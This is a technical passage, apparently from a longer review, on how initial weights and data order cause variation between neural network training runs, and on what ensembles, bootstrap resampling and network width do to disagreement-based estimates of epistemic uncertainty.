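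Linear models provide a check because their standard loss has no ridges. When Summers and Dinneen changed one bit in a linear model, training stayed almost the same throughout and no test predictions changed. Adding one fully connected hidden layer was enough to produce a standard deviation of 0.28 points in accuracy.

If differences need time to grow, the sources should be easier to tell apart after short training. Jordan found this with 4,000 runs per setting, using a new training program whose figures differ slightly from those given earlier. After four passes through the data, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.45 points with everything varied and 0.38 with only the initial weights varied. After 64 passes, the standard deviations were 0.160 and 0.158, a difference that chance could explain. When Jordan multiplied a single initial weight by 1.001, short runs disagreed on 7.0–7.5% of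 test images, compared with about 8.5% for entirely new seeds. After 128 passes, disagreement was 5.14% with the single changed weight and 5.19% with new seeds.

The growth also occurs after the early phase of training. In another experiment, Summers and Dinneen kept runs identical at first and then let one source of randomness vary. Accuracy varied nearly as much when the runs separated after 50 of the 500 passes as when they differed from the start, and the variation fell only gradually when they separated later.

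Training amplifies tiny differences less on easy tasks. On handwritten digits, networks that started from different weights disagreed on 0.54% of test images. Networks that differed by one bit disagreed on 0.30%, and their scores were much more similar. Completely new initial weights therefore had a larger effect here than an amplified one-bit change.

These results partly reconcile the studies. With a low learning rate or short training, a network stays closer to its starting point, so the initial weights matter more. In the extreme case described by the theory of very wide networks, the data order has no effect and part of the initial function survives training. Fully trained networks of ordinary size behave differently from this on images like those they were trained on. The disagreement among them shows that training can reach many functions that fit the data, as the Bayesian view holds.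 However, a one-bit change can produce as much disagreement as drawing new initial weights from the supposed prior.

### Why the sources have no fixed shares

It is hard to say what percentage of the variation comes from the initial weights, because the percentages for different sources can add up to more than 100%. *Pre-training under infinite compute* gives an example with language models of 300 million parameters. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the initial weights did, and 0.0072 when only the data order did. Squaring these to get variances, varying only the initial weights produced 86% as much variance as varying both, and varying only the data order produced 77%, for a total of 163%.

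To see where the excess comes from, divide the joint variance into three parts. Let A be the initial weights' own effect, meaning how much the average result over all data orders changes from one set of initial weights to another. Let B be the data order's own effect, defined in the same way. Let C be the part that depends on the particular combination. Then, on average over the value at which the other source stays fixed,

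variance with only the initial weights varied = A + C

variance with only the data order varied = B + C

variance with both varied = A + B + C

The first two lines both include C, so their sum exceeds the joint variance by C.

In the extreme case, where training strongly amplifies small differences, 100% and zero are both correct answers to how much of the variation comes from the initial weights. Varying only the initial weights produces all the variation, but holding them fixed while other sources of randomness vary removes none of it. A game with two coins works in much the same way. A player wins a point if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. Flipping either coin alone produces as much variation as flipping both, yet neither coin has an effect of its own, because the average result is zero whichever way it lands.

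Applying the three equations to the two experiments that report all the necessary figures gives these rough estimates:

| Experiment | Initial weights' own effect | Data order's own effect | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image networks, Banerjee and colleagues | 2% | 71% | 27% |
| Language models, *Pre-training under infinite compute* | 23% | 14% | 63% |

The estimates for the language models are very imprecise because each setting had only five runs. If the losses follow a bell curve, five runs with a standard deviation of 0.0082 are compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.005 to 0.024. The results are even compatible with two equal effects whose variances add, since each source alone would then have a standard deviation of 0.0058, which is within that range. The estimates for the image networks rest on 200 runs per setting, but the 2% still can't be distinguished from zero.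 The results of both experiments may also depend on the value at which the fixed source was held.

Larger experiments give stronger evidence that the sources' shares of the variance do not sum to the total. In Summers and Dinneen's 14-layer networks, varying each of four sources alone gives variances that sum to 3.2 times the variance from varying all four together. Bouthillier and colleagues also warn against adding the contributions, because the sources are not independent.

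The three equations also show that varying a source and fixing it are different tests. Jordan cites Bhojanapalli and colleagues, who found that fixing the initial weights reduced disagreement but fixing the data order did not, so the initial weights had some effect of their own in their networks. This is consistent with an experiment in which varying the data order alone produces a lot of disagreement, because that disagreement can come from C.

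Removing a source of randomness can increase the variation between runs. Jordan trained one group of networks without data augmentation and another with augmentation but only a fifth of the data. Both groups averaged 87.5% accuracy, but the variance between runs was 3.5 times larger without augmentation. Randomly altering the images evidently changes what the networks learn as well as adding noise. Splitting the original variance into percentages by source would not have predicted this result.

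### Fine-tuning from shared weights

Most users of large models start from weights that someone else has trained. They may add a new output layer with random weights, then train either that layer alone or the whole network. Runs that start this way share nearly all their initial weights, so one might expect them to agree.

Banerjee and colleagues tested the simplest version by adding a new output layer to an image network pretrained on ImageNet and training only that layer, 90 times with different seeds. In results revised in 2025, they report much less variation than among their small networks. Each network they list disagreed with the others on an average of about 45 to 50 of the 8,000 test images, compared with about 460 to 550 for the small networks.

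Much of this difference comes from higher accuracy. The fine-tuned networks made about 60 errors each, against roughly 700 for the small ones. For every 100 errors by a typical network, two fine-tuned networks disagreed on about 77 images and two small networks on about 70. The shared weights made the networks more accurate but did not make them agree more than their error rate would suggest. This is surprising because an output layer on fixed features is a linear model, and longer training should bring all its runs to nearly the same solution. These runs stopped after five passes, close to that solution, so some of the initial differences may have remained.

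When fine-tuning adjusts the whole network, small differences can grow again. Banerjee and colleagues caution that their result does not extend to all pretrained models, and cite Dodge and colleagues, who fine-tuned BERT with many combinations of initial weights and data orders. Some initial weights and some data orders were better than others, so both seem to have had separate effects in that case. Jordan found large real differences in quality between runs of the larger BERT model, and cites a suggestion by Mosbach and colleagues that training longer with a smaller learning rate reduces this instability.

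More recent studies of fine-tuning seldom separate the sources of variation. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) and *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), described earlier, each seed set both the output layer's initial weights and the order of the examples, so the results cannot show which was responsible for the variation.

The same question arises with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that users train while leaving the pretrained ones unchanged. In LoRA, a common type, the adapter multiplies two thin matrices, one starting with random numbers and the other with zeros. Their product is zero at first, so every run begins with the same predictions, whatever the random numbers are. Any disagreement between runs must therefore develop during training.

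### An experiment that could settle the disagreement

The existing studies differ in network, learning rate, batch size, length of training and measure of variation, so their results do not conflict as directly as they seem to. A better test would vary two sources of variation in a grid, for example by combining 20 sets of initial weights with 20 data orders and training all 400 networks on hardware that rounds identically every time. Jain and Bates used such a grid for seeds and reweighted training sets. Training 400 networks as small as Jordan's would be a modest experiment.

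For each test input, the researcher would average the predicted probability over the 20 data orders, separately for each set of initial weights. The variance of these 20 averages estimates

A + (B's share of zero) + C/20

since every average covers the same 20 data orders, which leaves no contribution from B. The same calculation with the roles reversed gives B + C/20, and the variance over the whole grid then determines all three parts. Repeating the grid at several learning rates and training lengths would test whether A shrinks as small differences have more opportunity to grow. A version with adapters would show whether their random numbers have any lasting effect of their own.

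If A were large, networks with the same initial weights would have something in common whatever order the data came in, and the initial weights would help select the solution. If C made up nearly everything, the members of an ensemble could all start from the same weights, see the data in different orders, and disagree as much as if they had started from different weights.

The grid should also include unfamiliar inputs. All the comparisons between sources above used test data similar to the training data, but people rely on disagreement most when an input is unlike anything the network has seen. In the theory of very wide networks, training leaves the initial function unchanged far from the data. The initial weights could therefore have a large effect of their own on unfamiliar inputs, even if they have none on ordinary test images.

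## What averaging over initial weights removes and what it leaves

Averaging the predictions of several training runs cancels part of the difference between them, whatever its cause. This lowers the expected error of the prediction, which is why people often say that ensembles reduce epistemic uncertainty. Averaging does not change how much the members disagree, though, and that disagreement is the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

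### The variance of an average

Suppose a researcher repeats a whole study many times, each time with a new training set and m new seeds, and records the averaged prediction for one input. The m networks in each study learn from the same training set, so averaging them cannot cancel the effect of that particular set. Their seeds are independent, however, and the average of m independent deviations has 1/m of the variance of a single one. Hence

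variance of the average = data variability + procedural variability / m

Huang and colleagues state this result for very wide networks, but the argument needs only independent seeds and a shared training set.

Suppose data variability is 0.04 and procedural variability is 0.10. A single network then has a variance of 0.14, and an average of five networks has a variance of 0.06. Averaging more networks cannot reduce the variance below 0.04.

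| Networks | Variance of the average | Part due to seeds | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Unlimited | 0.04 | 0 | 0.10 |

The last column shows the variance between members, computed with the standard formula, which divides the sum of squared distances from the members' average by m. It rises with m because the members lie closer to their own average than to the average over all possible seeds. Multiplying by m/(m − 1) corrects this and gives 0.10 for every ensemble of two or more. A larger ensemble therefore has a more stable average, but its members disagree about as much as those of a smaller one.

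In every row, the last two columns add up to 0.10, so disagreement estimates the variance that averaging has already removed from the prediction. Someone who reports 0.10 as the uncertainty of a five-network average is describing the procedural variability of one network. The procedural variability left in the average is only 0.02, which is the corrected disagreement divided by five.

Averaging also does not change bias. If the networks' predictions are too high by 0.3 on average over training sets and seeds, the expected squared error is 0.09 higher in every row, which raises it from 0.06 to 0.15 for five networks. A disagreement of 0.10 would overstate the error without this bias and understate it with the bias, and we can't tell from the members' predictions whether the bias is present.

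Other things that ensemble members share behave like the training set. To save computation, a developer can train one network part of the way, copy it, and finish each copy with the data in a different order. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) tested this with small models that predict text character by character, in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. According to the curve they fitted, sharing the first half of training removes about 63% of the disagreement between independent runs and the same share of the benefit from averaging. Training five such copies takes as much computation as three full runs, but by these figures averaging them would improve the prediction less than averaging two independent runs.

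### Why the average scores better than its members

For squared error, the benefit of averaging follows from simple algebra. Let pᵢ be the probability that member i gives to a class, p̄ the average of these probabilities, and y the outcome, which is 1 if the class is correct and 0 if not. Writing pᵢ − y as (pᵢ − p̄) + (p̄ − y) and squaring gives

average of (pᵢ − y)² = (p̄ − y)² + average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

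The cross term disappears because the distances pᵢ − p̄ add up to zero. Adding up over the classes turns the squared errors into Brier scores:

Brier score of the average = average Brier score of the members − variance between members

Abe and colleagues print this identity with the sign reversed, which would make the average worse than its members. The inequality just before it has the correct direction.

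Suppose two ensemble members give class A probabilities of 90% and 60% in a two-class problem. If A is correct, their Brier scores are 0.02 and 0.32, with an average of 0.17. The averaged prediction of 75% scores 0.125. The improvement of 0.045 equals the variance between the members, summed over the two classes (0.0225 each). If B is correct, the members score 1.62 and 0.72, with an average of 1.17, and the averaged prediction scores 1.125, so the improvement is again 0.045.

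This guarantee compares the ensemble only with its average member. When A is correct, the first member alone does much better than the ensemble. The guarantee also doesn't cover accuracy. If three networks give the correct one of two classes probabilities of 60%, 60% and 10%, two of the three choose correctly, but the average is 43%, so the ensemble chooses the wrong class.

More disagreement between ensemble members is no advantage if it comes from making the members worse. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues penalized ensemble members for agreeing. Disagreement rose at every model size, but the members' own losses also rose, which largely cancelled the benefit.

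A similar rule holds for the logarithmic loss used to train most classifiers, but the result depends on how one averages. In the example, averaging the probabilities lowers the loss by 0.020 if A is correct and by 0.223 if B is. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities, then exponentiating and rescaling so that the results add up to one, is the same as averaging logits. This lowers the loss by 0.067 whichever class is correct. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues prefer this version as a measure of disagreement because its value depends only on the predictions.

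They use it to split the average member's avoidable loss, meaning the loss above the minimum that the noise in the outcomes allows:

avoidable loss of the average member = improvement from averaging + avoidable loss of the ensemble

The improvement from averaging can be called the visible part of epistemic uncertainty, because disagreement among the networks reveals it, and the remainder can be called the invisible part. An error that all the networks make belongs entirely to the invisible part. For language, nobody knows the minimum loss exactly, so the size of the invisible part can only be estimated.

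### How large the gains are and how fast they level off

The improvement from averaging m networks equals their measured disagreement, so it should grow in proportion to 1 − 1/m. Two networks should achieve half of the possible improvement, five 80% and ten 90%. This relationship is exact for the Brier score, on average over seeds, and approximate for the logarithmic loss when the networks' predictions are close together.

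Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' ImageNet results fit this rule closely. Ten networks lowered the loss by 0.170, from which the rule predicts a reduction of 0.151 for five. The measured reduction was 0.150. Going from five networks to ten therefore doubles the computation and adds an eighth to the improvement.

How much averaging improves accuracy depends on the task. In Jain and Bates's experiments, averaging 25 networks raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 83% to 89%, and averaging ten raised it from 55% to 59% on a version of ImageNet with very small images. Averaging 25 language models fine-tuned to sort news articles by topic left accuracy unchanged at 94%.

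Language models trained on little data benefit considerably from ensembling. *Pre-training under infinite compute* studies how best to use a fixed amount of text when computation is plentiful. Most of its experiments repeat the same 200 million tokens, or fragments of text, several times, and its ensembles average logits. The best single model with 300 million parameters had a loss of 3.57. As the number m of models with the same settings increased, the ensemble's loss approached an estimated limit of 3.34, with the gap shrinking roughly as 1/m. That limit is lower than the 3.43 estimated for a single model of unlimited size.

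The best settings for one model were not the best for a large ensemble. More passes through the data and a weaker penalty on the weights lowered the estimated limit to 3.27. An ensemble of eight models, evidently trained with such settings, reached 3.32. If the distance to the limit shrinks exactly as 1/m, one of these models alone would have a loss of about 3.67, clearly worse than 3.57. The variance formula explains how this can happen, since fitting the training data more closely tends to lower bias and raise variance, and an ensemble can average away the part of the variance that comes from the seeds. A designer who plans to average should therefore accept less stable members than one who plans to use a single network.

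The eight-model ensemble's loss was 0.25 lower than the best single model's, so it typically gave the correct next token a probability about 28% higher. The researchers had the ensemble generate text and trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of this text and the original. The new model had a loss of 3.36, keeping most of the ensemble's improvement while using an eighth of the compute to run. However, it doesn't provide several predictions to compare.

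The same study trained a published model with 3 billion parameters further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. On three mathematics tests, one such model averaged 35.8%, two together 38.8%, four 40.4% and eight 40.6%. One model trained on 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. Two models gave 62% of the improvement that eight gave, and four gave 95%, so the scores levelled off slightly faster than the rule for losses predicts.

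All eight models started from the same published weights, so random initial weights cannot explain these gains. In the study's other experiments, which trained models from scratch, varying only the initial weights or only the data order gave most of the benefit of varying both. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that changing the data order along with the initial weights increased disagreement by only about 4% over changing the initial weights alone. The source of randomness between runs seems to matter little for improving predictions.

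Despite these gains, in most of the comparisons by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, a single larger model had a lower loss than an ensemble with the same total number of parameters or the same training compute.

### Removing the variation with one extra network

Averaging cancels procedural variability slowly, since halving what is left takes twice as many networks. Huang and colleagues propose to remove all of it with a single additional network. They call the result a procedural-noise-correcting predictor, and it takes three steps:

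1. Draw random initial weights and train a network on the real data.
2. Go back to the same initial weights and train a second network on the same inputs, but replace each outcome with the average output of untrained networks at that input. With the usual initial weights, this average is zero.
3. Subtract the second network's prediction from the first network's. If the average in step 2 is not zero, add it back.

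Away from the training inputs, both networks' predictions still contain the same remnant of the initial function, so subtracting one from the other removes it.

The earlier example with one training point, in which k was 0.8 at the nearby input, shows this. In one run, the untrained network gave 0.5 at the training input and −0.3 at the nearby one, and after training it predicted 0.9 at the nearby input. If it had been trained towards zero instead, it would have predicted −0.3 + 0.8 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.7 there, a difference of 0.9 − (−0.7) = 1.6. In the other run, the two predictions are 2.02 and 0.42. The difference is again 1.6, which equals the average prediction at the nearby input over all initial weights.

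For very wide networks, Huang and colleagues prove that the corrected prediction always equals the average of an infinite ensemble. The subtraction in the earlier formula cancels everything that depends on the particular initial weights. In this idealised setting, subtracting the initial function throughout training would have the same effect without a second network.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on artificial data whose outcomes were sums of sine curves with very little noise. The table gives the average squared error, in ten-thousandths, for two of their sixteen settings.

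| Setting | One network | Ensemble of two | Ensemble of five | Corrected predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 features, 1,024 examples | 8.5 | 5.9 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| 16 features, 128 examples | 90 | 75 | 64 | 60 |

These results are also consistent with the 1/m law. If the corrected predictor contains no procedural variability, the 8-feature errors should be 2.0 + 6.5/2 = 5.3 for two networks and 2.0 + 6.5/5 = 3.3 for five. The measured errors are slightly higher, but well within their variation over ten repetitions. With 16 features and only 128 examples, two thirds of a single network's error remained after the correction. Averaging over initial weights could not have removed that part, which came from the shortage of data and any bias.

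The corrected predictor also reduces the computation needed to measure data variability. One way is to divide the training data into batches, compute a corrected prediction from each, and use the spread between them to build a confidence interval. In theory, two batches are enough, which means training four networks. But the interval is then wide, because a 95% interval based on two predictions must extend 12.7 standard errors to each side instead of the usual two. The alternative is to compare a corrected prediction from the full data with one or more from resampled data.

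Huang and colleagues repeated each experiment with 100 new training sets. Across the sixteen settings, the 95% intervals from batches contained the true value 95% to 99% of the time, and those from resampling contained it 97% to 100% of the time. Intervals from Monte Carlo dropout contained it 86% to 99% of the time, although they were often just as wide. Coverage fell short in a few further experiments. The figures in the main comparison are for a single test input in the middle of the training range, where prediction should be easiest.

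The method's assumptions differ greatly from ordinary practice. The theory covers only numerical outcomes and, like the earlier formula, assumes idealised training in which the order of the data has no effect. The test networks had two hidden layers, each with 32 times as many units as there were training examples. With 1,024 examples, that makes more than a billion connections between the two layers.

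Summers and Dinneen's one-bit experiments give reason to doubt that the correction works for ordinary networks, because even tiny differences between runs grew during training. The correction changes all the training outcomes, so the second network could easily end up with a remnant unrelated to the first network's. Subtracting an unrelated remnant of the same size would double the procedural variability instead of removing it.

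### Training the members on resampled data

Members can also differ in their training data. In the bootstrap, each network trains on its own random resample of the original examples, so the spread between networks includes data variability as well as procedural variability. In the example from the beginning of this section, the spread would be about 0.14 instead of 0.10 if resamples differed from one another as much as new training sets would. The difference between the two spreads would be an estimate of data variability, but it may be too small to measure reliably. In the tests by Jiménez and colleagues, resampling hardly changed the spread.

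Resampling reveals data variability but does not generally remove it. Suppose someone estimates an average from the measurements 1, 2 and 6, which gives 3. Resamples of these numbers have averages ranging from 1 to 6, which shows how imprecise an estimate from three measurements is. But the mean over all possible resamples is 3 again, even if the true average is 5. Similarly, averaging networks trained on resamples does not generally correct errors caused by an unrepresentative original dataset. Averaging over resamples can still reduce data variability for methods whose predictions change abruptly when the data change slightly, such as decision trees.

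Neural networks usually predict worse when trained on resampled data. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) compared ensembles with and without resampling in simulations based on eight datasets, with 100 runs for each. The resampled ensembles had larger errors on all eight, by between 3% and roughly 40%. The paper attributes this to each member effectively learning from less data, since a resample leaves out some examples.

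Missing examples do not fully explain the drop in accuracy. Jain and Bates kept every example but gave each one a random weight, and their networks still became less accurate. The last column of the table gives results for averages of networks trained on the same reweighted data with different seeds.

| Task | One network, original data | Ensemble, original data | One network, reweighted data | Ensemble, reweighted data |
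|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83% | 89% | 80% | 88% |
| ImageNet, small images | 55% | 59% | 51% | 55% |
| News articles | 94% | 94% | 93% | 93% |

Uneven example weights waste information because a few examples count for too much. When estimating a simple average, n examples with weights this uneven are worth only about n/2 equally weighted ones, and the same is true of ordinary resampling. Averaging over seeds recovered most of the loss from reweighting on CIFAR-10, but none of the four points lost on ImageNet.

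The case for resampling is stronger when the aim is to measure uncertainty. *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) examines ensembles of linear models whose members include randomised prior functions, the fixed random functions described earlier. With suitable settings, adding the bootstrap makes the distribution of the members exactly equal to the Bayesian posterior. The paper proves that without the bootstrap, unbiased ensembles remain at least a certain distance from the posterior, and that this distance depends on the strength of the signal relative to the noise. As in the one-point example, this may be because networks that all fit the same noisy measurement do not reflect how a different measurement would have changed their predictions.

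A user who wants both accurate predictions and an estimate of data variability can handle the two tasks separately. The most thorough design trains a full ensemble on every resample, but training five networks on each of 50 resamples takes 250 runs. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* proposes a compromise that needs less computation. It predicts with an ordinary ensemble trained on all the data and uses a form of the bootstrap only to estimate the uncertainty.

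## Whether disagreement shrinks as networks grow

Large networks trained from different initial weights often disagree less than small ones do. They may learn more from the same data, which would leave less room for their predictions to differ. But a large network may also average over much of the randomness in its initial weights, as an ensemble does. Disagreement would then shrink even where the predictions were no closer to the truth, and it would understate epistemic uncertainty most in the largest networks.

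### Ensembles of ensembles

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, starts with a case in which averaging is certainly the cause. Take several groups of networks, average the predictions within each group, and measure how much the group averages disagree. As the groups grow, every average approaches the average over all possible seeds, so the disagreement between groups goes to zero, although nobody has added any training data. Kirsch calls this "epistemic uncertainty collapse" and proves it with an identity:

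mutual information among all networks = disagreement between groups + average disagreement within groups

Making the groups larger turns disagreement between groups into disagreement within them, which a comparison of the averages cannot detect.

Kirsch demonstrated this with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10. (A caption calls them ResNet-50 networks, but the text and the training details specify a smaller design, Wide-ResNet-28-1.) The groups ranged from 24 single networks to two groups of twelve. If single networks have variance v across seeds, the expected variance between the averages of groups of M is

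v × (1/M − 1/24)

The variance is 0.96v for single networks and 0.04v for groups of twelve, a 23-fold drop. Kirsch measured mutual information instead, which also fell steadily on SVHN house-number images and became slightly worse at distinguishing them from CIFAR-10 images. Random forests showed the same drop on a small regression problem, so the effect isn't specific to neural networks.

The lower disagreement correctly reflects that an average of twelve networks depends less on its seeds than one network does, but it is misleading when used to judge the rest of the error. Averaging improves the predictions while reducing the share of the remaining error that disagreement reveals. In the earlier example, with a data variability of 0.04 and a procedural variability of 0.10, disagreement between single networks reflects 0.10 of a total variance of 0.14, or 71%. For averages of ten networks,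 it reflects 0.01 of 0.05, or 20%.

### Averaging inside one network

Kirsch suggests that a single wide network behaves like an ensemble, because each unit adds up contributions from many units in the previous layer, and random differences between these contributions partly cancel. An ensemble of wide networks would then behave like an ensemble of ensembles.

Kirsch looked for this effect by training ensembles of ten networks on handwritten digits. The narrowest networks had hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and in each wider network both layers were larger by the same factor. The last column of the table shows how well mutual information distinguishes pictures of clothing from digits, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5.

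| Width factor | Mutual information, digits | Mutual information, clothing | Accuracy on digits | Detection of clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.228 | 98.0% | 0.824 |
| 4 | 0.023 | 0.192 | 98.6% | 0.840 |
| 32 | 0.011 | 0.110 | 98.7% | 0.847 |
| 128 | 0.010 | 0.110 | 98.5% | 0.848 |

Disagreement about clothing halved as the networks widened, although none of them had trained on clothing, so greater knowledge cannot easily explain the drop. Detection of clothing as unfamiliar still improved slightly, because disagreement about digits fell even more. Mutual information was about six times higher for clothing than for digits in the narrowest networks and more than eleven times higher in the widest. The inputs kept their ranking but the values shrank, so a warning threshold chosen for a narrow network would miss many unfamiliar inputs in a wide one.

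Kirsch also tried to recover the lost disagreement from parts of one network. Kirsch searched a network of width factor 64 for ten sets of weights that each still classified the training digits well but overlapped as little as possible. These ten sub-networks had nearly as much mutual information as ten separately trained networks of the same width. That could save computation, but disagreement had already shrunk among networks of that width. The search also rewarded differences between the sub-networks, so their disagreement depends partly on the size of the reward. The original network's entropy was better at detecting clothing than the entropy of the sub-networks' average prediction.

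Kirsch used a simpler method for large image networks, many of which average information from all regions of an image just before the final prediction. Removing this step gives a separate prediction for each region, up to 49 in the ResNet designs. Disagreement among the regions often identified unreliable predictions better than the original network's entropy did, but calibration was worse, and correcting the networks' confidence removed much of the advantage. Regions can also disagree because the object fills only some of them, which has little to do with epistemic uncertainty. Kirsch describes the results as mixed and does not claim that they prove internal averaging.

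### Large networks with little data

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found that epistemic uncertainty can be low when a network has seen few examples, although it should be highest then. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes and used mutual information to measure epistemic uncertainty. With more than about a thousand images, mutual information fell as the training set grew, as it should. With fewer images, it rose as the training set grew and hardly differed between correct and incorrect predictions.

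Fellaji and Pennerath then varied both the amount of data and the width of simpler networks with two hidden layers. On handwritten digits, wider networks disagreed less for any given training set. On CIFAR-10, disagreement was low for the widest networks with the least data, where they had expected a peak, and this is the "hole" in the paper's title. Monte Carlo dropout produced a similar pattern. With these wide networks and little data, disagreement was lower on SVHN images than on CIFAR-10 images, so using it to detect unfamiliar images was worse than guessing. The same failure occurred in small networks with plenty of data, so network size is not the only cause.

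Part of the hole may come from too few training steps on small datasets. The simpler networks made 200 passes through the CIFAR-10 images, the limit that Wimmer and colleagues also used. If every member still gives nearly equal probabilities to all ten classes, the members' average entropy is close to its maximum, so mutual information must be close to zero. This does not explain why wider networks also disagreed less on the digits, where accuracy was high.

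### Pairs of estimates that cannot occur

The entropy formula limits how much epistemic uncertainty a small ensemble can show. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) show in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* that some pairs of aleatoric and epistemic values are impossible with a finite number of members.

Suppose each of five members gives one class a probability of 100%, so the aleatoric estimate is zero. If all five choose the same class, the epistemic estimate is zero too. If one member dissents, the average is 80% to 20% and the epistemic estimate jumps to 0.500 nats. Nothing in between is possible without some doubt in at least one member. Let four members be certain of class A, and let the fifth give class B a probability of s. Then

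aleatoric = h(s) / 5

total = h(s/5)

where h(s) is the entropy of a two-class prediction with probabilities s and 1 − s. Its maximum is log 2, so the aleatoric part never exceeds log(2)/5 = 0.139 along this curve. With N members, the limit is log(2)/N.

| Fifth member's probability for B | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Epistemic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0019 | 0.0016 | 0.0003 | 17% |
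| 1% | 0.014 | 0.011 | 0.003 | 22% |
| 10% | 0.098 | 0.065 | 0.033 | 34% |
| 50% | 0.325 | 0.139 | 0.186 | 57% |
| 100% | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 100% |

For two classes, these are the highest epistemic shares that five members can have at each level of total uncertainty. When the total is below about 0.26 nats, the aleatoric estimate must exceed the epistemic one, whatever the members predict. Adding members raises the limit, which at a total of 0.098 nats is 34% with five members and 49% with ten.

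Christensen and colleagues prove that curves of this kind stay at or below log(2)/N for any number of classes. For two classes, they also prove that the curves are the edge of the forbidden region. For more than two, this is a conjecture, which their simulations and trained networks support.

They also trained EfficientNet image networks with between 4 and 41 million parameters on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits, leaving three classes out of each dataset as unfamiliar inputs. The epistemic and aleatoric estimates were both lower in the larger networks, and the epistemic share fell to about 20%. The larger networks were also more accurate and better at detecting the missing classes. The aleatoric estimate was often better at detecting them than the epistemic one.

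The forbidden region helps explain the falling share, since larger networks made more confident predictions and so had lower total uncertainty. It does not explain why they were more confident or why the epistemic estimate itself fell. It is also unclear whether larger ensembles help mainly by shrinking the region, as Christensen and colleagues suggest. The usual formula underestimates mutual information when an ensemble has few members. After a correction for this bias, the average epistemic estimate stayed mostly flat as members were added, except in ensembles with fewer members than classes.

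### What happens at infinite width

Kirsch connects internal averaging to the theory of very wide networks and says this theory predicts that all initial weights lead to the same function. This conflicts with the closed form given earlier, in which part of the initial function survives training. The closed form is correct for the theory Kirsch cites. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) proves that, over random initial weights, the predictions of infinitely wide trained networks follow a bell curve whose variance is generally above zero away from the training data.

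The same theory casts doubt on Fellaji and Pennerath's expectation that epistemic uncertainty keeps rising with the number of parameters, because exact Bayesian inference in an infinitely wide network also gives a finite variance.

Disagreement can still fall as width grows toward this limit. Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, separate the effect of the random initial function from that of random differences in the kernel, which exist only at finite width. The effect of the kernel differences shrinks in proportion to 1/width, while that of the initial function remains. If the initial function contributes a variance of 0.36, as at the nearby input in the one-point example, and the kernel differences add 20/width, the total is 0.56 at width 100, 0.38 at width 1,000 and never less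 than 0.36. Only the kernel part depends on the training outcomes, so their effect on disagreement shrinks as the network widens and disappears at infinite width.

In Kirsch's results on digits, disagreement seems to level off above zero as networks widen. Disagreement about clothing did not change between width factors 32 and 128, whereas a decline in proportion to 1/width would have reduced it by three quarters.

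Other ways of scaling the initial weights do make the disagreement vanish as the network grows. Suppose the output is the sum of n hidden units, each multiplied by a random weight with mean zero. If the weights have a typical size of 1/√n, the variance of the sum is about n × 1/n = 1 at any width. If their typical size is 1/n, the variance is about n × 1/n² = 1/n. With 10,000 units, the initial output has a standard deviation of about 0.01 under the second scaling, compared with 1 under the first.

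Such a network can still learn, because training moves the weights in a coordinated way. If each of the 10,000 weights changes by 1/10,000 in the right direction, the output changes by 1. Each weight's change is then as large as the weight itself, and the units in earlier layers also change what they respond to. Researchers call this feature learning. With the larger weights, a tiny relative change in each weight produces the same change in output, so the features stay almost the same. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, prove for a broad family of scalings that a usable infinite-width network either learns features or has a fixed kernel, but not both. They also prove that in every feature-learning limit the output is exactly zero before training.

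*Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (Geiger, Spigler and colleagues, 2019) tested both cases on small image networks, with 20 sets of initial weights per setting. The variance between runs fell in proportion to 1/width whether or not the networks learned features. This agrees with Lee and colleagues, because Geiger and colleagues subtracted each network's initial function from its output, which leaves only the variation that disappears as width grows.

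| Scaling | Initial function at infinite width | Disagreement due to initial weights |
|---|---|---|
| Standard or tangent-kernel | Random | Falls to a positive level |
| The same, with the initial function subtracted | Removed | Falls to zero |
| Feature-learning | Zero | Falls to zero |

Kirsch's statement is therefore correct for networks that learn features, but not under the theory cited to support it. The appeal to internal averaging is sound for these networks because the output is a sum over so many random units that the particular draw stops mattering. Infinitely wide networks with this scaling would agree whether they were trained on ten examples or ten million, provided they saw the examples in the same order, so one could not tell from their agreement how much they had learned.

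### Whether the remaining error shrinks too

In experiments by Geiger and colleagues, disagreement between networks shrank as width increased, but the average of 20 networks had almost the same test error at every width. Widening a network improved its predictions only by reducing the variation between runs, which averaging could have done as well.

Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, found that networks had to be wider to match each other on harder tasks. They trained networks with feature-learning scaling, mostly without repeating data. On a set of five million small images, networks with as few as 128 channels per layer closely matched the widest ones, even in their outputs for individual test images. A close match required a width of about 512 on ImageNet and about 4,000 on a language-modelling task. Networks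 of different widths diverged later in training, and narrower ones diverged sooner.

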